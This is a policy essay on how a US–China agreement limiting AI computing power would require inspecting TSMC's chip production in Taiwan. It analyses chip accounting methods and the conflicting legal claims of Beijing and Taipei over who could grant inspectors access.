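# Taiwan's political status and the inspection of TSMC under a US–China agreement on computing power

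## Why an agreement on AI chips would reach TSMC, and who governs Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest contract chipmaker in the world. It makes only chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, whose processors train and run most large AI systems. Its most advanced factories are on Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people with its own elected government. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island as its territory. The United States is Taiwan's main supplier of arms but has no formal diplomatic relations with it.

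Under a compute agreement, states agree to limit or disclose the AI chips they hold or the computing done on them. If the United States and China concluded one, neither could check the other's total with much confidence without knowing how many chips TSMC had made. Someone would have to examine TSMC's production, probably from inside its fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Permission to enter a fab has to come from an authority with power over the site, and any written rule about entry has to name that authority or avoid naming it. Beijing (the PRC government) and Taipei (the government in Taiwan, formally the Republic of China, or ROC) disagree about which authority that is.

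### Counting chips from the factory outwards

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking AI chips to searching for data centres, because the chips have a narrow supply chain. A determined state might hide a data centre, and new training methods let many small sites work together as one large one. Under Scher and Thiergart's approach, inspectors first establish where the chips are, either from declarations backed by physical inspection or by monitoring the fabs. They then track the chips with cameras in data centres or with hardware on the chips that reports their location.

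The bookkeeping behind this is chip inventory accounting: checking declared chip production against shipments, stocks and installed chips, so that missing chips show up as a gap. At the factory the sum is simple:

opening stock + good chips produced − chips shipped − chips scrapped = closing stock

Further along the chain, inspectors compare the number of chips shipped with the number they find installed, in storage or proven destroyed. Any shipped chips still unaccounted for are due to either an error or a diversion.

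The weak term is "good chips produced", because a fab never turns a whole wafer into working chips. If a fab processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large AI processors, it could make at most 600,000 chips. At a 60% yield it would have 360,000 working chips to sell, and at 70% it would have 420,000. A manufacturer that achieved 70% but declared 60% could leave 60,000 chips out of its accounts, and every later check on shipments and data centres would still balance. Scher and Thiergart are concerned about sites with as few as 5,000 chips, which could combine for one large training run. The undeclared chips in this example would fill twelve such sites. Inspectors could detect a false yield from the fab's test records, but not from customs forms or data centre visits.

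A count at the fab covers only new chips, so an agreement would also need a baseline for the millions already in use. The agreement would have to cover production in mainland China too, where Huawei and other firms are building an alternative to Nvidia's products. Access to those plants would be hard to negotiate, but nobody disputes that Beijing has the authority to grant it.

### What inspectors would do inside a fab

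The research on verification treats fab inspections briefly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose using them to establish how many chips a plant makes and to confirm that the chips have the features an agreement requires. To estimate output, inspectors could identify the plant's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and its presence shows what class of chip a plant can produce. The number of machines and the floor area set an upper bound on output. To check the chips' features, inspectors could sample them, perhaps midway through production. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could be present continuously instead of visiting at intervals.

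Such an upper bound is loose for TSMC. The same machines print phone and laptop processors, so a limit on the total number of advanced chips reveals little about how many were for AI. Accounting for every chip would take more detailed evidence, and what that would involve has to be inferred from the accounting itself and from practice in other fields. Inspectors would want the number of wafers entering each production line, the designs printed on them, the test results that determine yield, and the records of scrap. They would also want cameras or seals where finished wafers await collection, and some control over what leaves the building. They would then need to repeat much of this at the advanced packaging plant, which joins processor and memory dies into finished AI chips. Packaging provides a useful cross-check because the processor dies that arrive should match the finished chips and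 rejects that come out.

Arms control has examples of most of these measures. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tour a plant, agree an inspection plan, examine the site and review its records. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on nuclear material. Wasil and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, as an example of continuous presence. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and, at its gate, checked vehicles large enough to hold a missile. Chips are much harder to stop at a gate, because one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which would hold some 1,500 candidate processors in the example above. Exit checks at a fab would therefore depend heavily on accurate records, which is an argument for keeping inspectors on site continuously.

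The more thorough the access, the more it affects trade secrets and national authority. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge both concerns and suggest limiting access to protect confidential information. They class inspections as "access-dependent", meaning that the state under suspicion must approve them. That description fits a data centre in Nevada or Guizhou, but in Taiwan the states under suspicion would be the United States and China, while approval would have to come from Taiwan's government, which might not be a party to the agreement.

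### How much of the supply chain is in Taiwan

Writers often quote figures for Taiwan's share of chip production without saying what they measure. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chipmakers, estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, and South Korea had the rest. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 as plants open elsewhere. The still popular figure of 92% is the same two organisations' earlier estimate for 2019. The 69% and 92% figures both measure installed capacity and include chips for phones and computers. Taiwan's share of AI processors alone is probably higher than 69%, because Nvidia and most of its rivals use TSMC, and Samsung, the main Korean producer, makes few large AI chips.

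TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, estimated that TSMC earned about 70% of worldwide contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025. That share covers both old and new types of chip and includes revenue from TSMC's plants abroad.

Advanced packaging was even more concentrated than chipmaking in late 2025. TSMC did nearly all of its packaging for Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan, and wafers from its new fab in Arizona had to be shipped across the Pacific to be finished. Taiwanese officials commonly put Taiwan's share of AI server assembly at around 90% in 2024 and 2025, but this figure counts the output of Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron wherever they produce it, including at their large factories in Mexico and the United States. Inspectors could therefore do much of the server counting outside Taiwan, but they would need access to the fabs and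 packaging plants in Taiwan if production stayed where it was in 2025.

### Who governs Taiwan

Japan ruled Taiwan as a colony from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the ROC, then the government of China, took control. The ROC then lost a civil war on the mainland to the Communist Party, which proclaimed the PRC in Beijing in October 1949. By the end of that year the ROC government had moved to Taipei. Each claimed to be the only lawful government of all China, but the PRC has never governed Taiwan.

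The ROC kept China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the PRC in Resolution 2758. Whether the resolution also settled Taiwan's status is still disputed. On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised the PRC as the sole legal government of China and ended official relations with Taipei. In Taiwan, the ROC moved from one-party rule to democracy, and voters first elected a president directly in 1996.

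Under its one-China principle, Beijing maintains that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the PRC is its sole legal government. Washington has a one-China policy, under which it recognises the PRC as the government of China and acknowledges Beijing's claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. The word "acknowledges" has let American governments deal with both Beijing and Taipei for more than four decades.

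The United States deals with Taipei through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) instead of an embassy, as directed by the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in March 1979. AIT is a private non-profit corporation funded by the US government. It issues visas and employs diplomats, though it is not formally a diplomatic mission. Its counterpart in Washington is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). The two offices sign agreements that governments would ordinarily sign, including a trade agreement in June 2023, and US law gives those agreements effect. The arrangement works because it lets Washington make agreements with Taiwan without taking a position on the status of the Republic of China (ROC).

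For an inspection, control of Taiwan's territory and recognised sovereignty over it are separate questions. Taipei controls the territory. Its officials decide who lands at the airport, its police and courts enforce the law in the science parks where TSMC operates, and its customs service clears the chips for export. Sovereignty in the international sense depends partly on how other states treat a government, and Taipei is weak in this respect. Only about a dozen states have formal relations with it, and it has no seat at the United Nations. Most governments recognise Beijing as the government of China, and many of them accept its claim to Taiwan, but Beijing has no power to send inspectors to Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters.

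An inspection agreement would have to account for both Beijing's claim to Taiwan and Taipei's control of it. If Beijing consented to inspections on Taiwan's behalf, the agreement would imply that the PRC has authority over the island. If Taipei signed as a state alongside the US and China, it would imply that Taiwan is a separate country. Leaving Taipei out of the text would avoid offending Beijing, but inspectors would still need visas from Taipei to enter Taiwan.

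### Where US–China talks on AI stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first meeting produced no signed commitment on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On the eve of the September talks, Trump said superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI, would be a big topic, but he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (The News International, 2026).

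At the Washington summit, the two governments nonetheless agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel depends on each side choosing to tell the other what has happened, and it requires no inspectors or count of chips.

After Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He also said they "didn't get into the definition" of the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he spoke against strong regulation of AI, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

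The most specific result came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a detailed version would concern military command, and counting TSMC's wafers would not help confirm it.

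The two governments are moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that there were few Chinese orders for it. If this continues, most of TSMC's AI output will go to the United States and its partners, and Beijing will have more reason than Washington to want that output counted. Washington would be more concerned with smuggling and China's own fabs.

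Trump next expects to see Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026), published on 5 December. AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as the issues left for that meeting. Neither government has announced a way to verify what they have agreed on AI, or any limit on chips that would need verifying. No government is known to have proposed inspecting TSMC, so any account of how Beijing or Taipei would respond to such a proposal must be inferred from their conduct on other questions.

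## Beijing's position: Taiwan is Chinese territory and cannot be a party

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives Beijing's fullest recent account of who may act for Taiwan in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025). The paper restates the one-China principle and gives the reasoning behind it, most of which concerns events in 1945, 1949 and 1971.

### One state with a new government

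In the ministry's account, China changed its government in 1949 but remained the same state. "Republic of China" was China's official name when it helped found the United Nations in 1945. The Communists then overthrew the government and renamed the country. The ministry holds that their new government inherited all of China's rights, including sovereignty over Taiwan, and that the officials who retreated to Taipei kept the old name but no longer had authority to act for China or any other state. It concedes that the two sides of the Taiwan Strait are "yet to be fully reunified", but maintains that China's sovereignty was never divided.

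This argument works only if Taiwan was already Chinese in 1949. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong (2025), says Taiwan returned to China on 25 October 1945, when Chinese officers accepted Japan's surrender in Taipei. The United States holds that documents from the Second World War period did not determine Taiwan's political status. A spokesperson for AIT, the unofficial American mission, said this in September 2025, and the State Department confirmed it, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In the peace treaty that took effect in 1952, Japan gave up Taiwan without naming a recipient.

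Beijing's claim does not depend on governing the island, so evidence that Taipei runs the airports and the courts does little to rebut it in Beijing's eyes. Beijing is more concerned with how other states treat Taipei, so it pays close attention to signatures, titles and office names. An inspection agreement would involve all of these.

### What Resolution 2758 decided

The General Assembly adopted *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35. The resolution restored all the PRC's rights and recognised its representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China to the UN. It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the ROC's president, from the UN and its related organisations. Its operative part does not name Taiwan or the Republic of China.

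To explain the omission, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the Assembly could not have expelled the "Republic of China", because the group in Taipei was no longer the government that had signed the UN Charter. It says the Assembly could not have expelled "the Taiwan authorities" either, because only states send representatives to the UN and Taiwan is not a state. The ministry also notes that a rival American draft to seat both governments never came to a vote once the Assembly had adopted Resolution 2758, and it takes this as a rejection of "two Chinas". It adds that UN lawyers have since described Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status".

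Taipei's foreign ministry replied that Resolution 2758 neither makes Taiwan part of China nor gives the PRC the right to represent it at the UN (Taipei Times, 2025). The United States agrees that the resolution settled who holds China's seat and left Taiwan's status open. It made a similar point privately in an unsigned diplomatic note in 2007, which *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access* (Drun and Glaser, 2022) describes. By 2024, senior State Department officials were publicly contesting Beijing's reading while still taking no position on sovereignty over the island, according to *Senior US Officials Push Back against the PRC Misusing UNGA Resolution 2758* (Global Taiwan Institute, 2024).

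Taipei and Washington have the better case on the text. The Assembly can decide whose delegates to seat, but the UN Charter gives it no general power to award territory. The 1971 debate also supports Beijing less than its ministry suggests. The ministry says an overwhelming majority of countries recognised Taiwan as part of China, but Drun and Glaser reproduce speeches from states that voted for the resolution and held a range of views about the island.

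The UN's later practice gives Beijing's position more support, since the Secretariat treats Taiwan as a Chinese province. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* attributes this partly to Chinese pressure and partly to officials who misunderstood the resolution or went along with Beijing's reading. An inspectorate attached to the UN would probably treat Taiwan the same way. Beijing has also persuaded governments to cite the resolution when they break off relations with Taipei or exclude it from bodies outside the UN.

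### Which agreements Beijing protests against

The United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement on 15 January 2026 that cut tariffs on Taiwanese exports and directed investment into American technology. When a reporter asked about it the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Beijing objected to any government that recognises it negotiating or concluding agreements with Taiwan that have "sovereign connotations and an official nature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2026*, 2026).

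The formula implies that an agreement could lack sovereign connotations, but Beijing has not published a test for deciding which agreements do. In 2013, when Beijing was on good terms with Taipei, it raised little objection to trade agreements that Taiwan signed with New Zealand and Singapore. Cross-strait relations may therefore matter as much as the wording.

Guo made a broader objection at the same press conference, when he was asked about a former Japanese chief cabinet secretary who had met Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. He said China opposed "official interactions of any form" between Taipei and countries that recognise Beijing. A visit by American officials to count wafers in Hsinchu would plainly be such an interaction.

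Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles policy towards the island, attacked the trade agreement on other grounds. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, has translated the office's statements from that month. On 21 January its spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, called the agreement a "selling-oneself contract" and an act of collusion between foreign forces and separatists. The US commerce secretary had spoken of moving 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain to the United States, and Peng said this would turn a "technology island" into a "hollow island". He made the same complaint about TSMC's investment in Arizona. Beijing thus presents TSMC as the property of the people of Taiwan, which Washington is taking from them. It could easily describe American inspectors in the fabs as a further step in that taking.

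How far Beijing goes beyond verbal protest seems to depend on the other country. In November 2021 Taipei opened an office in Lithuania with "Taiwanese" in its name, although Beijing insists that such offices use "Taipei". Beijing imposed sanctions, recalled its ambassador and downgraded relations, according to the reference page *Foreign relations of the ROC*. Beijing also cuts ties at once with any state that recognises the ROC. The United States signed a far larger agreement with Taipei in January 2026, yet Xi received Trump in Beijing four months later.

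### What each side reported from Shenzhen

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026 contains two sentences on Taiwan. Xi said the US side should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to relations, and Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) includes another translation, in which Xi says Washington must "keep doing the right thing". The word "keep" suggests that Beijing was fairly content with American conduct. The White House was then holding up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which Trump had described as a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing. The Chinese account did not mention arms sales, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should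 do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

Trump's list of the topics he and Xi discussed did not include Taiwan. He told reporters that they had talked about AI, trade and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Chinese account left out chip controls and the trade truce.

The two earlier summits of 2026 followed the same pattern. In May China called Taiwan "the most important issue" in US–China relations, while the first White House summary did not mention it, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *FPRI Experts React* (2026) observed. In September the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned Taiwan and the White House fact sheet again did not, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Beijing had been pressing Washington to go further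 and say that it "opposes" Taiwan's independence. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said after the September summit that American policy had not changed, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported.

The United States has long used the phrase "does not support", so Trump conceded little if he used it. The difference between the two governments' accounts is more relevant to a compute agreement. They have shown that they can do business while each publishes its own version of what they said about Taiwan. That would be harder with an inspection agreement, because both would have to sign the same text on who gives inspectors access.

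### If Taipei signs as a party

Beijing has never addressed the inspection of TSMC, so its likely view of each arrangement must be inferred from these positions. That view is easiest to infer for a three-way agreement in which Taipei signs alongside Washington and Beijing and grants access in its own name.

An agreement with Taipei as a party would weaken the claim that the PRC is the only government entitled to represent Taiwan. It would do more damage than the January trade agreement, because Beijing itself would be accepting Taipei's signature. Other governments could then ask why they should refuse to sign agreements with Taipei when Beijing had done so. Beijing could prevent this without sanctions or military exercises by declining to sign.

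Some evidence suggests that Beijing would accept Taiwan's participation on other terms. Taiwan is a member of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where it takes part as an "economy" under the name Chinese Taipei and does not send its president to summits. In November 2026 Beijing admitted Taiwan's delegation to Shenzhen. Its leader was Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer. A deputy secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council came with him, which AsiaOne called a rare trip to China for an official of that rank. But APEC members' commitments are voluntary, so accepting Taipei there is a much smaller step than accepting its legally binding promise to admit inspectors to territory that Beijing claims.

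### If TSMC counts as Chinese production

Beijing could instead propose listing the fabs in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan in China's own declaration, which would strengthen its claim to Taiwan more than any other form of inspection. If Washington signed a text with that list attached, it would be treating Taiwan as Chinese territory for the purposes of the treaty. That would go well beyond the 1979 communiqué, in which the United States only acknowledged China's position.

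Counting Taiwan's output as China's could also put China over its production limit. Suppose the agreement let each side produce five million AI processors a year, and that plants in mainland China made one million, TSMC's plants in Taiwan eight million, and plants in the United States one million. China would be counted as producing nine million, four million over its limit, even if American companies had bought nearly all of TSMC's output. The United States would be well within its limit while its companies received most of the world's AI processors.

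Beijing could not correct the excess either, because it could not order TSMC to cut production. Nor could it check the figure that it had itself declared. It would be held responsible for decisions made by a company in Hsinchu under laws passed in Taipei, and every breach would remind the other parties that the PRC does not govern the island.

The size of the problem depends on what the agreement limits. If it limited the chips each side holds, a processor made in Taiwan and installed in Texas would count against the United States. The only chips Taiwan would add to China's total would be those physically on the island, such as TSMC's unshipped stock and the processors in local data centres. That would be far fewer than if chips were counted where they were made, but Beijing would still be giving up part of its allowance for machines it could not use.

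Beijing would probably seek to have Taiwan's output reported under a Chinese heading but not counted towards any limit. Washington would have little reason to agree, since it would be making a large concession on sovereignty and getting no access in return. If the agreement held China responsible for the fabs, Chinese officials might also argue that they needed authority over them, beginning with the right to approve or accompany inspectors.

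Taipei would still have to grant access. The two sides have a channel that Beijing regards as domestic, made up of two semi-official bodies, one from each side, that concluded more than 20 agreements between 2008 and 2015. In principle, Taipei could use it to supply production records without Beijing treating this as diplomacy. However, in statements translated by Taiwan Security Monitor, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office insists that the channel can reopen only if Taipei accepts the "1992 Consensus", Beijing's name for an understanding that both sides belong to one China. Lai's government rejects that condition.

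### If Washington arranges access with Taipei

Under US-only monitoring, Americans would check TSMC's production by arrangement with Taipei, presumably through an agreement between AIT and its Taiwanese counterpart, TECRO. Washington would pass the results to Beijing. Beijing would regard the agreement as an official one of the kind Guo condemned in January. The agreement would also confirm that Taipei decides who enters the fabs.

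The additional harm to Beijing's claim would be modest, because Washington and Taipei already make agreements in this way and Beijing already protests. Beijing would sign only the agreement with the United States. If that agreement cited the arrangement with Taipei as the source of the figures, Beijing would have endorsed in writing something it calls illegitimate. If it cited only production data supplied by the United States, Beijing could accept the data and continue to denounce the method.

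A formal protest is therefore close to certain, if only because silence might look like consent. Beijing could also hold military exercises, sanction the people involved or put pressure on TSMC, which has a fab in Nanjing. Its most effective response might be to restrict American access to plants and data centres on the mainland, since Washington would want that access as much as Beijing wanted figures from Taiwan. The aftermath of the January agreement suggests a milder outcome, but it is an imperfect guide because Beijing had no part in that agreement and did not have to receive anything under it.

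### What Beijing would gain from a count

Beijing's main reason to tolerate an arrangement is that the United States depends on TSMC. Without figures from Taiwan, an agreement would subject China's own fabs to inspection while Beijing had to accept Washington's word about the larger share of world production. Refusing all access to TSMC on grounds of sovereignty would therefore protect American companies from inspection.

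Beijing can already estimate some of this from Nvidia's published revenue and market analysts' tracking of TSMC's packaging capacity. A count would add the most where public information is thin, as with processors that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres, or chips for government use. Production records would also show American computing power some time before it came into use, because an advanced chip spends months in the fab and the packaging plant before anyone installs it. China would reveal little in exchange at these sites, because American export rules have left TSMC with few advanced AI chips to make for Chinese designers.

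According to Xinhua, Xi called in Shenzhen for the United States and China to coordinate against the safety risks of AI. If Beijing wants limits on AI as well as talks about it, it needs a way to know whether the United States is keeping to them, and a count of chips might help.

Still, Beijing would not necessarily rank chip data above its claim to Taiwan. It has called Taiwan the most important issue in US–China relations and has never said anything similar about computing power. It would also have reason to fear the precedent, because Taipei and its supporters would cite any arrangement Beijing tolerated when later disputes arose over health, aviation or trade. Beijing might therefore ask for concessions in return for its tolerance instead of refusing outright. Its requests in 2026 suggest that it would ask the United States to declare its opposition to Taiwan's independence or to end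 arms sales to Taiwan. Trump's remark about the $14 billion arms package gives Beijing some reason to think that he would discuss ending the sales.

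## Taipei's position: no one enters without its consent

Even if Beijing tolerated a count of TSMC's chips, Taipei could prevent one, because it controls Taiwan's borders, science parks and exports. An inspector who arrived under a treaty that Taipei had not accepted would have no right under local law to enter a fab, question its staff or copy its records, and the police could treat a refusal to leave as trespass.

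Taipei could also tell TSMC to refuse. The company remains subject to Taiwanese law as it expands abroad, as the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* points out. The government used to require TSMC to keep its overseas production one or two generations behind its plants at home, but in March 2025 the institute described this restriction as recently lifted. A state investment fund also owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on its board. None of these powers depends on other states recognising the ROC.

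### Visitors from the PRC

Taiwan has a separate statute, the *Act Governing Relations Between Peoples of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland* (2003), usually called the Cross-Strait Act. It applies "before national unification" and distinguishes the "Taiwan Area", which the government in Taipei effectively controls, from the "Mainland Area", the rest of the ROC's nominal territory. PRC nationals are therefore not foreigners in Taiwanese law, and they enter on a permit instead of a visa. Article 10 forbids them from activities outside the permit's purpose, and Article 11 requires separate approval before anyone in Taiwan employs them. An inspector who is a PRC national would need the same permit whether they worked for Beijing or for an international inspectorate.

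In principle the government could issue permits for an inspection without amending the act. It has admitted senior PRC officials before, including Zhang Zhijun, then head of Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, who toured the island in June 2014. But Zhang came for talks and had no power to demand records. Inspectors under arms-control treaties also usually have immunity from arrest, and Taiwan has no law granting it to PRC officials. In 2013 Taiwan's cabinet proposed such a law so that Beijing's semi-official negotiating body could open an office on the island, but the legislature never passed it.

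TSMC's own staff would need permission too. Article 33-1 of the act bars Taiwanese people and companies from cooperating with the PRC's party, military or government bodies unless the authorities approve. In 2019, according to the Taipei Times, Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council warned that anyone who joined a committee drafting a "one country, two systems" plan for the island would break this rule and could face repeated fines of NT$100,000 to NT$500,000 (about US$3,000 to US$16,000). Such fines would be trivial for TSMC, but it depends on the government for land, power and export permits, so it would be unlikely to defy it.

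### Core technology and economic espionage

The National Security Act would apply to inspectors of every nationality. Article 3 of the Act (*國家安全法*, 2022) protects trade secrets involving "national core key technologies", those whose loss would seriously harm Taiwan's security, industry or economy. It forbids anyone to obtain such secrets by theft, deception or coercion on behalf of a foreign country, the PRC or a body that either controls. It also forbids people who hold the secrets lawfully to copy, use or disclose them beyond their authority. Offenders face five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022).

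These provisions took effect after the government issued a list of 22 core technologies in December 2023, according to Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*. Chuang and Lin's *Taiwan to ban 22 national core key technologies from illegal outflow* reports that the list includes processes for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, along with related gases, chemicals, equipment and packaging methods. The government later added ten more technologies. TSMC makes all its leading AI chips with listed processes and packages them with methods that are probably listed too.

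Counting wafers would reveal little about how TSMC makes them. Yield records would reveal more, but inspectors would need them to detect a manufacturer that understated its output. Because an offence under Article 3 depends partly on a lack of authorisation, TSMC could probably show inspectors these records legally, provided that they used them only as agreed. An inspector who took away a process recipe could go to prison. Full immunity would remove that deterrent, so Taipei would have a strong reason to refuse it or limit it to acts within the inspection's terms.

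Taiwan has enforced these protections against people linked to friendly countries, so American inspectors could not assume that Taipei would overlook a breach. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, to ten years for stealing TSMC's data. Five months earlier prosecutors had searched the homes of a former TSMC executive suspected of leaking secrets to Intel. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (Taipei Times, 2026) describes both cases.

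Taiwan's export licensing may restrict data less than goods. In 2024 Mi-yong Kim, a former US Commerce Department official, pointed out that Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act regulates strategic "commodities" but does not mention technology, Focus Taiwan reported. On that reading, an inspector would need a licence to take a sample chip out of Taiwan but not a spreadsheet.

### What the legislature would have to approve

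President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) lost its majority in the legislature in January 2024. The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, can outvote it with the help of the smaller Taiwan People's Party. Any agreement that required a vote would therefore need support from at least one of these two opposition parties.

An agreement with Washington alone would follow the ordinary procedure for treaties. The legislature has to approve agreements that directly affect people's rights or require a change in the law, and an obligation on TSMC to admit inspectors would probably qualify. One precedent is the trade agreement that AIT and TECRO signed in June 2023, which the legislature approved the following month.

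An agreement with Beijing could be much harder to approve. Article 5-3 of the Cross-Strait Act, which Taiwan added in 2019, covers agreements with the mainland that have constitutional or major political effects. Before negotiations can begin, three-quarters of legislators must attend a vote and three-quarters of those present must consent. The legislature votes on the draft agreement under the same rule. The draft then goes to a referendum, where more than half of all eligible voters must support it.

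The legislature has 113 seats, so 85 members would have to attend. The DPP won 51 seats in 2024 and the KMT 52, so either party could block an agreement by staying away. The referendum would need nearly 10 million votes in favour, whereas Lai won the presidency with about 5.6 million. The government might argue that counting chips is a technical matter outside Article 5-3, but opponents could easily rebut this if the agreement allowed PRC officials into Hsinchu. Even agreements under the ordinary rules can fail. After Taipei signed a cross-strait agreement on trade in services in 2013, protesters occupied the legislature, which never ratified it.

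The requirements differ considerably by the nationality of the inspectors:

| Requirement | PRC inspectors | American inspectors | Third-country inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and work | Entry permit under the Cross-Strait Act, which Taipei can refuse | No visa for short visits; work permit or official status for long ones | Usually as for Americans, but any PRC citizens need the entry permit |
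| Cooperation by TSMC | Government permission under Article 33-1 | No special permission | Permission if the inspectors work with a PRC body |
| Protected technology | Authorisation from the owners of the secrets, with strict limits on use | Authorisation from the owners | Authorisation from the owners, with limits on passing data to Beijing |
| Immunity | A new law | An extension of the privileges that AIT's staff already have | A new agreement, and perhaps a new law |
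| Legislature | Approval, possibly with three-quarters votes and a referendum | Ordinary approval if the agreement binds TSMC | Ordinary approval, unless Beijing is also a party to the agreement with Taipei |

### Why Taipei might refuse

Taipei has received no proposal, but its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, described how it sees TSMC's role in a *Foreign Affairs* article published on 3 November 2026, "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan". He called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in a contest between the United States and China that he said would decide whether democracies or authoritarian governments set the standards of the digital era, according to Voice of America (2026). He argued that the United States needed an advantage at every layer of the industry, from energy and chips to applications, and that it needed Taiwan to get one.

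Reporting TSMC's output to Beijing would be hard to reconcile with that argument, because Taiwan would be helping its main adversary measure the advantage that Lin said it gives the United States. If the agreement also capped production, Taiwan would lose export income and some of its importance to Washington. Detailed records could show Beijing which buildings produce which chips, and where a blockade or a missile strike would do the most damage. Inspectors might also steal manufacturing know-how.

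Taipei has itself used chips as leverage. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy there, then reversed the decision two days later. Lin said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would need to respond if others harmed its interests, according to the Taipei Times. The quick reversal suggests that Taipei is cautious about using this leverage, but it does not mean that Taipei would let others take it away.

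How the agreement is negotiated could matter as much as its terms. If Trump and Xi settled the inspection rules and then presented them to Taipei, Lai would have to defend an agreement about his country's largest company that he had no part in writing. Any role for PRC officials would be even worse for him, because Beijing could present even a wafer count as its first exercise of authority on the island, and later ask to inspect ports or laboratories.

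The KMT would probably object to different things. During the 2022 elections, its politicians complained that the DPP was "gifting" TSMC to the United States, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. They could easily make the same complaint about American inspectors in the fabs. But the KMT accepts the 1992 Consensus, so if it won the presidency in January 2028, it might be more willing than Lai to send production records to Beijing through the semi-official channel. The two parties' records therefore suggest opposite preferences about who should receive the data, and an agreement meant to last would have to survive a change of government.

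### Why Taipei might agree

An inspection agreement would offer Taipei a role that other states usually deny it. The US State Department lists 25 signatories to the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative on secure chip supply chains that began in December 2025. Taiwan is not one of them, although it makes most of the chips concerned. The department calls it a "Non-Signatory Participant", which supports the declaration through a separate joint statement with the United States, Voice of America reported. Even Washington keeps Taiwan off such a list, so Taipei might value an agreement that made its officials responsible for admitting inspectors and certifying their figures. Taipei accepted the lesser title, which suggests that it would not insist on signing an inspection agreement as a state.

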